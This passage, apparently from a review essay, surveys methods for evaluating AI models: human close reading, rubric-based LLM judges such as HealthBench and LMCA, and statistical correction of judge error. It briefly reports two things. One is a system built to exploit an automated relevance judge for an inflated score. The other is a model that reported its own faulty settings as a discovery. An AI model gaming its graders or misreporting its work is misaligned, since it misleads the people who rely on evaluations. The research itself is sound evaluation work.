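*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) similarly runs null tests, which look for a preference where there should be none, separately from tests of whether a judge is useful for a particular job. In a study of 102 items, the judging passed every null test but failed both strict tests of usefulness. Passing null tests therefore doesn't show that a judge is useful.

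The validity argument applies equally to careless human rating. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation, which found that instructions were vague and that criteria varied between studies and often went undefined. Replacing the LLM judge with a person who gives marks out of 10 would fix none of these problems. Close reading has an advantage only if readers write down what they found and where, so that someone who disagrees can look at the same passage.

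### Judging with the ability under test

Researchers who evaluate search engines have also argued about circularity. They rely on relevance judgments, which record whether a document answers a query. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Ian Soboroff argues that when a language model makes these judgments, a search system cannot be measured as better than the model, because it loses points wherever it finds something relevant that the model failed to recognize. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024), Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz add that developers can exploit an automatic judge. Clarke and Dietz entered a system designed to score well with such a judge, and it earned an artificially high score.

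The Remote Labor Index gives the clearest evidence of the problem in recent models. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. For each project, human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with that of the professional the client paid, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent had an automation rate (the share of projects that pass) of 2.5% when the index came out. Less than a year later, Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, reached 15.8%.

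Because this evaluation is expensive, the Center also built an automated judge. The judge is an AI agent that opens both pieces of work in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center tuned its strictness on four older models until its overall pass rate matched the human rate of about 3%. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Projects that people passed | Projects that the judge passed |
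|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% (15 of 240) | 17.9% (43 of 240) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% (20 of 240) | 18.8% (45 of 240) |

Even if the judge passed every GPT-5.5 project that people did, at least 28 of its 43 passes were mistakes.

One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from a 3D model, and the 3D model it made was crude and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry. The Center for AI Safety points out that operating professional software is among AI agents' weakest skills, so an AI judge has the same weakness as the agents it grades.

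There may be a second cause. In the Center's newer set-up, a critic agent reviews each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the worker revises it until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. Much of the work that reached the automated judge had probably already been accepted by a critic similar to that judge. Clarke and Dietz did something close to this on purpose. The people who evaluated the same work had no part in shaping it.

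*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) finds that an automated reviewer of AI-written research papers "cannot be trusted in isolation", and that reviewing the papers together with their underlying artifacts reveals three kinds of failure.

But the circularity argument has limits. Judging is often easier than doing, and many people can see that a chart is cluttered without being able to draw a better one. A judge may also have the ability it needs but fail to use it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong mathematics answers when it first solved each problem itself. The Remote Labor Index judge also ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The Center considers it good enough for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how much work AI can do. The argument is strongest where a judge needs the same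 skills as the worker, and where the result has to be an absolute level of performance instead of a ranking.

### Informal testing with a few favorite prompts

The most common form of close reading is much looser. When a new model comes out, people try it on a few prompts they know well and form an impression of the answers. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, did this with early access to Fable 5.2. One prompt asked the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take twenty minutes of Mollick's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and proposed a newsletter telling equipment sellers which public projects were coming up. Mollick, who evaluates business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students.

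In another prompt, Mollick asked for an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was joyless. After Mollick complained, the model produced a childish game that involved ringing bells. When it had to explain why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered, it wrote confident interpretations that didn't draw on what Auden had said about the poems. The model fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but identified none of them without his feedback. A fact-checker would have found little wrong with the first version, since Mollick's own checks turned up no major errors. Mollick also admits it is sometimes hard to tell a weakness in the model from a difference in taste or an unclear request.

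This sort of testing is quick and can turn up faults that no benchmark includes, but two careful users can come away with opposite impressions. Latent Space, a publication for software engineers who work with AI, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and tried it on every practical task its writers could think of, using more than 20 billion tokens. They concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer. In Epoch's test, the same model wrongly reported the effect of its own faulty settings as a discovery. Both reports may be right, because Epoch also found that the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding. But readers can't settle the matter from an impression alone if they don't know which tasks went badly or what counted as success.

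Epoch's tests show how an informal trial can become a formal one. Ho chose three tasks, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and judged whether the results were usable. Eight months later, Hong and colleagues had 11 tasks and a written rubric, and gave every model the same materials and a single attempt. Ho's trial was informative because the tasks came from real work and the standard came from people who needed the results, and Hong and colleagues kept both features.

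### A procedure for close reading

Suppose a company wants to compare three models on family advice and can pay two geriatric nurses for a total of 20 hours. Asking each model the same 30 questions gives 90 answers. If each answer takes ten minutes to read, one nurse can read all 90 in 15 hours, and the other can read 30 of the same answers in the remaining five.

The questions should differ in ways that could change the right answer. Versions of the driving question could vary whether the father has dementia or only poor eyesight, whether his daughter lives next door or abroad, whether the asker has already tried talking to him, and whether the asker is sure he is unsafe. The company should finalize the list before anyone sees an answer, so that nobody can add a question because a favored model does well on it.

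Someone else then removes the models' names, gives all the answers the same formatting and shuffles them. A nurse who uses a model regularly may still recognize its style, but won't know in advance which model's answer comes next.

For each answer the nurse writes a note before giving any score. A useful note quotes or points to a passage and says what the asker would be likely to do after reading it. Once a reader has put down a 7, the temptation is to write a note that justifies a 7. After all 90 answers, the nurse sorts the notes into kinds of failure, which might begin like this:

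| Note on an answer | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| "Tells her to take the keys tonight. She hasn't even talked to him yet." | Last resort comes too early |
| "Suggests the bus. She said he lives on a farm." | Ignores what the asker said |
| "'Be honest but kind.' So what does she say to him?" | Nothing to act on |

The nurse may not have recognized a kind of failure until the fortieth answer, and will then have to check the earlier answers for it before the counts are reliable. The counts might show that 9 of one model's 30 answers ignored what the asker said, while 12 of another's gave the asker nothing to act on. The two models could have the same average score even though their developers would need to fix different things.

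Readers' standards also drift as they judge. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight of the 234 entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one evening. Schipper expected the standard to slip between the first report and the seventh, and wrote down four points beforehand to hold it steady. It still dropped by three quarters of a level, according to a script. Schipper thinks careful reading doesn't prevent this. Shuffling the answers stops the drift from favoring one model, and rereading the first few answers at the end shows how large it was.

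The second nurse should first read a few answers without the list, to see whether the same kinds of failure turn up. This nurse then gets the definitions and labels the remaining answers without seeing the first nurse's labels, and the company calculates kappa for each kind of failure. If the nurses agree closely on whether an answer ignored what the asker said but hardly at all on whether it was too cold, the company can report the first count as a finding and the second as one nurse's opinion.

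### Objections and replies

The obvious objection is that close reading takes too long. Judges in Schipper's competition had 20 to 30 minutes for each report, so reading all 234 entries once would have taken between 78 and 117 hours. A developer who tests a new version of a model every week can't wait that long, and an audit for rare behavior covers far too many conversations for people to read. Defenders reply that reading serves a different purpose from scoring. Twenty hours of reading can show that a model ignores what people tell it, and the developer can then have an LLM judge check thousands of answers for that fault. This works for common faults, but a rare one may never appear in a small set, and then nobody knows to look for it. Any counts from a small set are also subject to sampling error.

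Critics also object that whoever chooses the questions can largely decide the result. Ho picked tasks that would be hard for AI. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D design and video, so a low automation rate there is weak evidence about written advice. Making a test harder can also distort it. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that the makers of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers, used language models to make the tasks more difficult, and that it is unclear how much this made them differ from actual work. Drawing questions from a record of what people asked helps, as does publishing the full list. Anyone can look through 30 questions and notice that none mentions dementia. Large automatic benchmarks have the same problem, but their size can make it harder to see.

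Perhaps the most serious worry is that readers find what they hope to find. Epoch's employees wrote the standard for deciding whether AI could do their own jobs. People with early access to a new model may be inclined to be impressed by it. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove this bias when the question is whether *any* model is good enough, because a reader who hopes the answer is no can be strict with all of them. Mixing in unlabeled human work is a better safeguard, since a reader who is too strict will also fail the humans. It also helps if the second reader expects the opposite result. Epoch did announce that a model could make its basic charts, and it now partly automates that step, which is one piece of evidence against simple wishful thinking.

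## The case for LLM judges that follow a standard written by experts

Under this middle position, experts decide what counts as a good answer, and a model only checks answers against their standard. After reading 90 answers closely, two geriatric nurses know what good advice about an elderly driver looks like. The company can't afford to have them read again every time a model changes, but it can pay them to write down what they were looking for.

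Supporters think that writing a standard and checking answers against it take different abilities. Deciding that a reply should raise the possibility of dementia takes clinical knowledge, but checking whether it does takes little more than careful reading. If supporters are right, a model that gives poor advice may still be a good checker, and the circularity argument is much weaker. A written standard also makes a score easier to dispute, because anyone can see which criterion an answer lost points on.

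### HealthBench

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it consists of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the next reply. A grader, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then decides whether the reply meets each criterion in the rubric.

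The rubrics are long. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,474 of the conversations to grade the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. The rubrics for these conversations contained 41,180 criteria, typically 12 per conversation, and about 30% of them described something to avoid.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain how the score works. Each criterion carries positive points for something desirable or negative points for an error or a danger. The score is the sum of the points for every criterion that the reply meets, divided by the total of the positive points available. Here is a small rubric of this kind for the driving question, applied to two new replies:

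| Criterion | Points | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the possibility of a medical cause, such as dementia | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Names another way for the father to get around | +5 | Met | Met |
| Suggests words for opening the conversation | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Tells the family to take the keys away as a first step | −6 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | | (8 + 5 − 6) / 16 = 0.44 | (5 + 3) / 16 = 0.50 |

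"Met" counts against a reply in the last row, because it means that the reply gave the harmful advice. Reply D wins, but if the penalty were 4 points instead of 6, Reply C would win with 0.56. A reply that only told the family to take the keys would score −0.38. HealthBench allows negative scores for single replies and limits only a model's average to between 0 and 1.

To test the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes these verdicts, which cover 29,511 cases. Each case pairs a reply with one of 34 criteria that many conversations share. Two to five physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

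The measure of agreement was *macro-F1*. For the verdict "met", precision is the percentage of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician agrees with, and recall is the percentage of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader also marks as "met". F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Like kappa, macro-F1 gives a low score to a grader that passes everything. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, but a grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44.

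GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, roughly the level at which physicians agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample of the cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from Google, which scored 0.698, while physicians compared with their colleagues scored 0.672. On these criteria, an LLM grader is about as good as an additional physician.

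The check covers only part of a HealthBench score, because physicians gave verdicts only on the shared criteria. About 85% of the criteria in the Google study applied to a single conversation. Such criteria may not be easy to apply. In a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues had pairs of physicians grade the same replies on case-specific criteria, and the two agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

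Graders can also apply the same fixed rubric differently. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the case-specific criteria and stricter on the shared ones. No single correction would align Gemma's scores with GPT-4.1's, so the paper compares models only when the same grader has scored them all.

### Rating arguments against a rubric

To apply most of HealthBench's criteria, a judge checks whether a reply contains something. A standard that takes real thought to apply is a harder test of the middle position. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the AI safety organization Redwood Research published the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which measures how well models reason about questions that neither experiment nor proof can settle. Its main component, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), tests how well models judge arguments in philosophy, decision theory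 and AI safety.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 expert ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. The team chose to rate arguments because people who will never agree on whether utilitarianism is true can often agree that an objection to it is relevant or that the objection fails.

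An earlier paper by much of the same team, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), includes the full rubric. Raters score each critique of a position from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. *Centrality* is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, and *strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims. The overall score starts from the product of the two, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes, and the rater adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material. For example, one critique argues that approval voting, which lets people vote for several candidates, still forces them to think strategically. Cooper rated its centrality 0.5 and its strength 0.67, which multiply to about 0.34, and gave it an overall score of 0.35. Three other raters gave it overall scores between 0.27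 and 0.35.

Even a leading model can badly misapply this rubric. One position text is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only describes a belief. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4, a leading model when the team ran the test in 2025, gave it 0.9. The real flaw is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave a critique that pointed this out between 0.95 and 1.

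To test how much the ratings depended on the rater, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. They were supposed to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed. In the 2025 account, each rater's first scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, on a measure that combines errors across the rubric. After the discussion, the difference was 0.06 to 0.07. Scores from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from that average by 0.17.

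Some of that convergence may come from people giving way in a long meeting, and each rater's own scores are part of the average. But the raters also largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on its conclusion, which is what the project had hoped for. Three large disagreements remained, including one over a critique about whether a person born without legs is any freer to walk than a person whose legs the government removed. The raters' intuitions differed on this, and their overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.

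### Why a perfect judge would score about 85

Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and it is 1 when they follow it exactly. A model would therefore score 100 only if its ratings matched the experts' average ratings perfectly, apart from a change of scale.

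But the experts' ratings contain errors. If an argument deserves 0.45 and the expert gave it 0.35 after a hasty reading, a judge that correctly answers 0.45 loses credit. As a simple model, suppose that each rating is the argument's true quality plus random noise. The share of the variance in ratings that comes from quality is then the square of the correlation between the ratings and true quality. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that a judge with the best possible ratings would score about 85. On the simple model, about 72% of the variance (0.85²) would then reflect quality and 28% would be noise.

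A judge that scored 95 would be worrying, because it would have learned to predict the raters' personal quirks. Agreement between raters also can't reveal mistakes they all share. The LMCA raters work in similar fields, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that other raters might have produced different results.

The whole index has a ceiling of about 91 because LMCA counts for 60% of it and the other two tests, on consistency and decision theory, have ceilings of about 100 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91). Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on August 10, 2026, at 73.6.

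The expert ratings can also help a model judge arguments that no expert has seen. Suppose a position text already has three rated arguments against it. One model writes a fourth, and another rates it after reading the rubric and the three scored arguments. These examples show the judge how the experts apply words like "central" and "refutes" to this text. Cooper and colleagues call the resulting ratings fairly accurate, though they don't yet use them in the index.

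Expert ratings can also serve as training data. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on a few hundred LMCA ratings and tested it on other critiques. In one test set, the untrained model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower, but to only 10% of equally poor critiques by people. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. Across all the tests, training closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement held when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the model hadn't just memorized phrases. The untrained model's errors may look worse than they would elsewhere, because the LMCA team deliberately collected some critiques that model judges overrated.

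### Reference answers, sources and tools

A rubric lists what the judge should look for, but the judge may also need facts to check the answer against. A reference answer can supply them, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test. For an open-ended answer, one alternative to a complete reference is to break trusted content into separate claims and attach a source to each.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, do this for Chinese-language medicine. Physicians divided the expected content of each answer into criteria, and every criterion that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a dated version of the source. A doctor who disputes a criterion can look up the passage. This also addresses the complaint in *GAPS* (2025) that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted their criteria without giving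 a transparent reason or a formal link to the medical evidence.

In November 2026 Zhao and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of 0.930 between their automated grader and the majority vote of three physicians, over 1,296 verdicts. Individual physicians averaged 0.904 when compared with their colleagues. Both figures are far above HealthBench's. The criteria were probably easier to apply, since the physicians also agreed so well, and a majority vote removes some individual mistakes from the standard. But all the answers came from one model, and the grader did worst at deciding whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient (0.848), which physicians also found hardest (0.801).

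Sources that experts select in advance can't cover every claim a model might make. You et al. argue that a judge restricted to the supplied text lacks two kinds of evidence. It can't tell whether an AI agent changed the file it says it changed, and it can't check a drug dose against prescribing information it never learned. It may also penalize a valid approach it doesn't recognize. Judges with tools can open the file or look up the dose. But when You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks, the gains were uneven. The benchmarks mostly tested which answer people preferred, and looking up facts may not help much with that. Results on LongJudgeBench, a test of judges on long answers, were also mixed for both rubrics and references.

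### What a rubric leaves out

A grader that follows a rubric can overlook a serious error if the rubric's writers didn't anticipate it. For example, if a reply to the driving question meets every positive criterion but also includes a made-up law that bans everyone over 80 from driving, the made-up law doesn't lower its score. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested for this by inserting errors into answers to medical questions, including 500 from HealthBench, and found that the rubrics could miss clinically important errors.

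The paper tests two remedies: adding criteria aimed at the inserted errors, and letting the grader consult retrieved documents. Both caught errors that the original rubrics had missed, but both also flagged the original answers, which makes the results hard to interpret. A catch-all criterion such as "contains a false medical claim" wouldn't solve the problem either, because the grader would need the medical knowledge that the rubric was supposed to supply.

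A rubric can also contain assumptions that hold only where its writers live. Hisada and colleagues compared a machine-translated version of 79 HealthBench conversations with one that physicians had checked and adapted for Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, available drugs and blood pressure guidelines. The two versions produced similar rankings of 18 models (Kendall's tau 0.82), which hid many wrong verdicts on individual answers. On the criteria that differed between the versions, 17.7% of the verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated the same grading.

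Defenders can point out that repairing the rubrics took fairly little expert work. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes with citations, and specialists wrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Two other physicians then reviewed each case and approved 93.6% of the criteria without objection. Specialists were still needed to change a rubric's structure or a criterion's weight, which the drafts couldn't be relied on to get right. A high approval rate is also weak evidence that a rubric is complete, because approving a sensible draft is easier than noticing what it omits.

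### Ticking items and judging the whole

Adding up points can reward an answer that covers many items over one that works as a whole. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed replies, both models' scores rose with length. An answer's other merits can also outweigh a dangerous instruction, as in the driving example with the smaller penalty. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by giving no points to an answer that makes a safety-critical error. LMCA's overall score addresses the broader problem by letting the rater consider the critique as a whole, though this makes the judgment less mechanical.

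The wording of the criteria also affects the score. "Names at least one of: the bus, a taxi, lifts from neighbors" gives full credit for a single suggestion, but only a third if it is split into three equal criteria. If one criterion requires all three, a reply with two suggestions gets nothing. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split criteria like these in three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' real chats. Regrading the same answers moved scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations. Writing criteria that each test one thing avoids the problem, but automatic checks for faulty criteria aren't yet dependable. One LLM judge flagged 29.6% of HealthBench Professional's criteria as combining several things, and the rate varied severalfold across five judges.

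### Criteria that change as people read

Experts may also not know their standard until they have seen some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* They asked nine developers to build automatic checks for a program that used GPT-3.5 to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The developers edited criteria that GPT-4 suggested, then marked outputs as good or bad while the system looked for checks that matched their marks.

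Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. Five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two, for example, at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Another had to rethink a rule about hashtags when the model turned "#Nike" into "Nike". One twice gave an output a bad mark without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks. These changes in the criteria differ from the slippage in Schipper's marks for the safety competition, where the written standard stayed the same but the reader applied it more leniently.

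The study was small, and each developer had at most 40 minutes, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on the outputs the developers happened to see. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep raising questions that the existing rules don't cover.

The usual solution is to read some answers before writing the rubric, as the nurses did with their list of failures. The company can then settle the rubric, as it does the questions, before it compares the next set of models. But new models will fail in new ways, so someone has to keep reading a few of their answers to find out how. When the company adds a criterion, a model can grade thousands of old answers against it at little cost. It makes sense to keep the existing verdicts on the unchanged criteria, because regrading would change some of them even though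 the standard is the same.

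## The case for treating an LLM judge as an instrument with measurable error

Epidemiologists can estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some cases and flags some healthy people, provided they know how often it does each. The fourth position applies the same approach to LLM judges. Its supporters have people score a sample of the answers, measure how far the judge's scores differ from the human scores, and correct the overall result, without trying to settle whether the judge deserves trust.

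In an analysis of papers on language generation, cited in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly checked it against people. Researchers who do check often stop too early. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a common pattern in which researchers report good agreement on a small sample and then analyze the judge's scores as if people had given them.

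### Repetition, prompts and scales

A good instrument gives the same reading when it measures the same thing twice. Language models generate text partly at random, so an LLM judge's verdict can change even when the answers and the prompt stay the same. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a test in which the judge's chance of preferring a given answer was between 20% and 80% for 43% of the answer pairs. For those pairs, a second run could easily give the opposite verdict.

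Averaging several runs reduces this random variation but not bias. If a judge tends to give Reply A two points too many, the average of ten runs will also be two points too high.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes guidance on auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. Google recommends scoring the same output several times and treating large swings in the score as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. It also recommends measuring the judge's agreement with experts using a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa.

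The rating scale can also affect a judge's scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. If the scale made no difference, an answer that got 4 out of 5 would also get 80 out of 100. The models came close to this on tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. On MT-Bench and SummEval, where quality is more a matter of opinion, their scores were much less consistent across scales.

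Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on all three scales. Li and colleagues measured absolute agreement, which falls if one side consistently scores higher than the other. Overall, the models agreed best with the students on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied between benchmarks.

In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff got a different result when they tested ten newer models with three prompt lengths and four scales, comparing the scores with people's ratings of how positive or toxic a sentence was. The finer scales, 0–1 and 0–100, gave slightly smaller errors than 1–7 and −3 to 3. On the −3 to 3 scale, the judges rated sentences as too toxic, probably because zero suggests "neutral" instead of the middle of the range. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so neither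 result shows that one scale suits every judge.

A scale with more points doesn't guarantee that a judge will make finer distinctions. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but its scores separated only three levels of quality as judged by people: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

The judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks had a mean bias of only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, but changing the scale alone could shift the bias by up to 0.93 points. Longer prompts with examples improved the toxicity ratings but made almost no difference to the other ratings.

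The researchers also had the judges mark answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer supplied. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers took the judges' verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the judge designs agreed, which settled 553 of the 600 answers. *Leniency*, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, varied much more than accuracy. It fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts and changed by up to 56.1 points when the researchers switched models. Making the models reason less affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

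A judge's leniency can change the measured pass rate even when its accuracy stays the same. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are good, and two judges each make four mistakes, so both are 96% accurate. The first passes four bad answers, which gives a pass rate of 84%, while the second fails four good answers, which gives 76%.

### Panels of judges

Google's third recommendation is to have at least two different models score the same output. Separate judges can also each score a single criterion, so that neat formatting doesn't raise the mark for accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2024 study in which a panel of smaller, varied models matched human judgments better than a single judge and cost much less.

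How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If three judges each get 20% of verdicts wrong independently, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all misjudge the same answers, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement makes the mistakes harder to notice.

Leniency is one fault that judges share. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, AICET, a research center at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models on judging whether feedback was valid. Every model recognized valid feedback more than 96% of the time, but AICET concluded that they were too agreeable. A vote among agreeable judges will still accept too much invalid feedback. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET did better by estimating each judge's error rates from five human-labeled datasets and correcting for them. This cut the largest error to 1.2%, about half that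 of the best 14-model panel.

Agreement among a panel's judges is also weak evidence that the panel can tell good models apart. In *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), three judges from different developers scored five small models' answers to Reddit questions. The judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.85, but half the answers they scored had been swapped with answers to other questions, which any competent judge can spot. The judges found only small differences between the five models. The models may have been similar, but high agreement on a mix of matched and swapped answers doesn't show that the panel could have detected a difference.

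### The alternative annotator test

Before using a judge in place of people, a researcher needs to know what agreement rate is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the judge with each human rater in turn. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. Suppose three nurses and an LLM judge each pass or fail the same 100 answers to the driving question:

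1. Leave out one nurse. For each answer, check how many of the other two nurses agree with the judge, and how many agree with the nurse you left out.
2. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge matches the other two at least as well as the left-out nurse does. Then calculate the share on which the nurse does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both shares.
3. Subtract a margin from the nurse's share to allow for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge wins the round if its share is higher than the reduced figure by more than chance would explain.
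4. Repeat this with each of the other nurses left out, and use a stricter statistical threshold to allow for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins at least half the rounds, which means two out of three here.

For scores on a scale, the test compares how far the judge and the left-out person are from the others' scores.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models from 2024 and ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed on SummEval or on MT-Bench, which had supplied the early evidence for LLM judges. When the prompt included four examples with human verdicts, two models passed on SummEval. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often made the results worse, and combining models and prompts didn't improve on giving one model examples. On a dataset of emotional support that chatbots had given to queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity but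 failed on four of the ten qualities, often ones that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human ratings at random for each item, swaps one for the judge's rating, and recalculates the agreement within the group. It repeats this many times with resampled items, and by default the judge passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than about 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of the combinations tested. The figure rose to 47% when each judge used its best prompt out of five, though some of those passes were probably luck, because the best prompt was chosen on the same data used for the test.

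The margin in the original test can let a judge win despite serious mistakes. Suppose the three nurses agree on 94 of the 100 answers, and each is outvoted on two of the other six. The judge sides with the majority on those six but contradicts all three nurses on 14 of the 94. In every round, the judge's share is 0.86 and the nurse's is 0.98. The margin for experts lowers the share the judge has to beat to 0.78, so it wins all three rounds, whereas the smaller margin for crowd workers lowers it only to 0.88, and the judge would lose all three. A larger margin for experts makes sense if only cost matters, but it makes the test most lenient where people may be relying on expert judgment.

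If all 14 of the judge's mistakes were bad answers that it passed, its pass rate would be 14 points too high, so a judge can meet the test's standard and still need a correction.

### Correcting a pass rate

For pass/fail verdicts, the correction requires two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails. Both come from a *calibration set*, a collection of answers that people and the judge have both marked. The estimate of the true pass rate is then:

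> (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. A model that gave only bad answers would still get a raw pass rate of 30%, and a model that gave only good ones would get 95%. Raw rates therefore span 65 points, and the formula rescales them to span 100. If one model has a raw rate of 0.80, its corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65, or 0.77. A second model with a raw rate of 0.74 gets a corrected rate of 0.68. The correction lowers both scores and widens the gap between the models from 6 points to about 9.

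Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and works out when the raw rate is too high or too low. For the judge above, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true pass rate of about 86%. The raw rate is too high for models below that level, with the largest error for the weakest, and too low for models above it.

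The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw rate appears to be. After 2,000 verdicts, a raw rate of 80% seems accurate to within 2 points. But if the calibration set has only 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, the corrected rate of 77% has a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 84%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true rate, except where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

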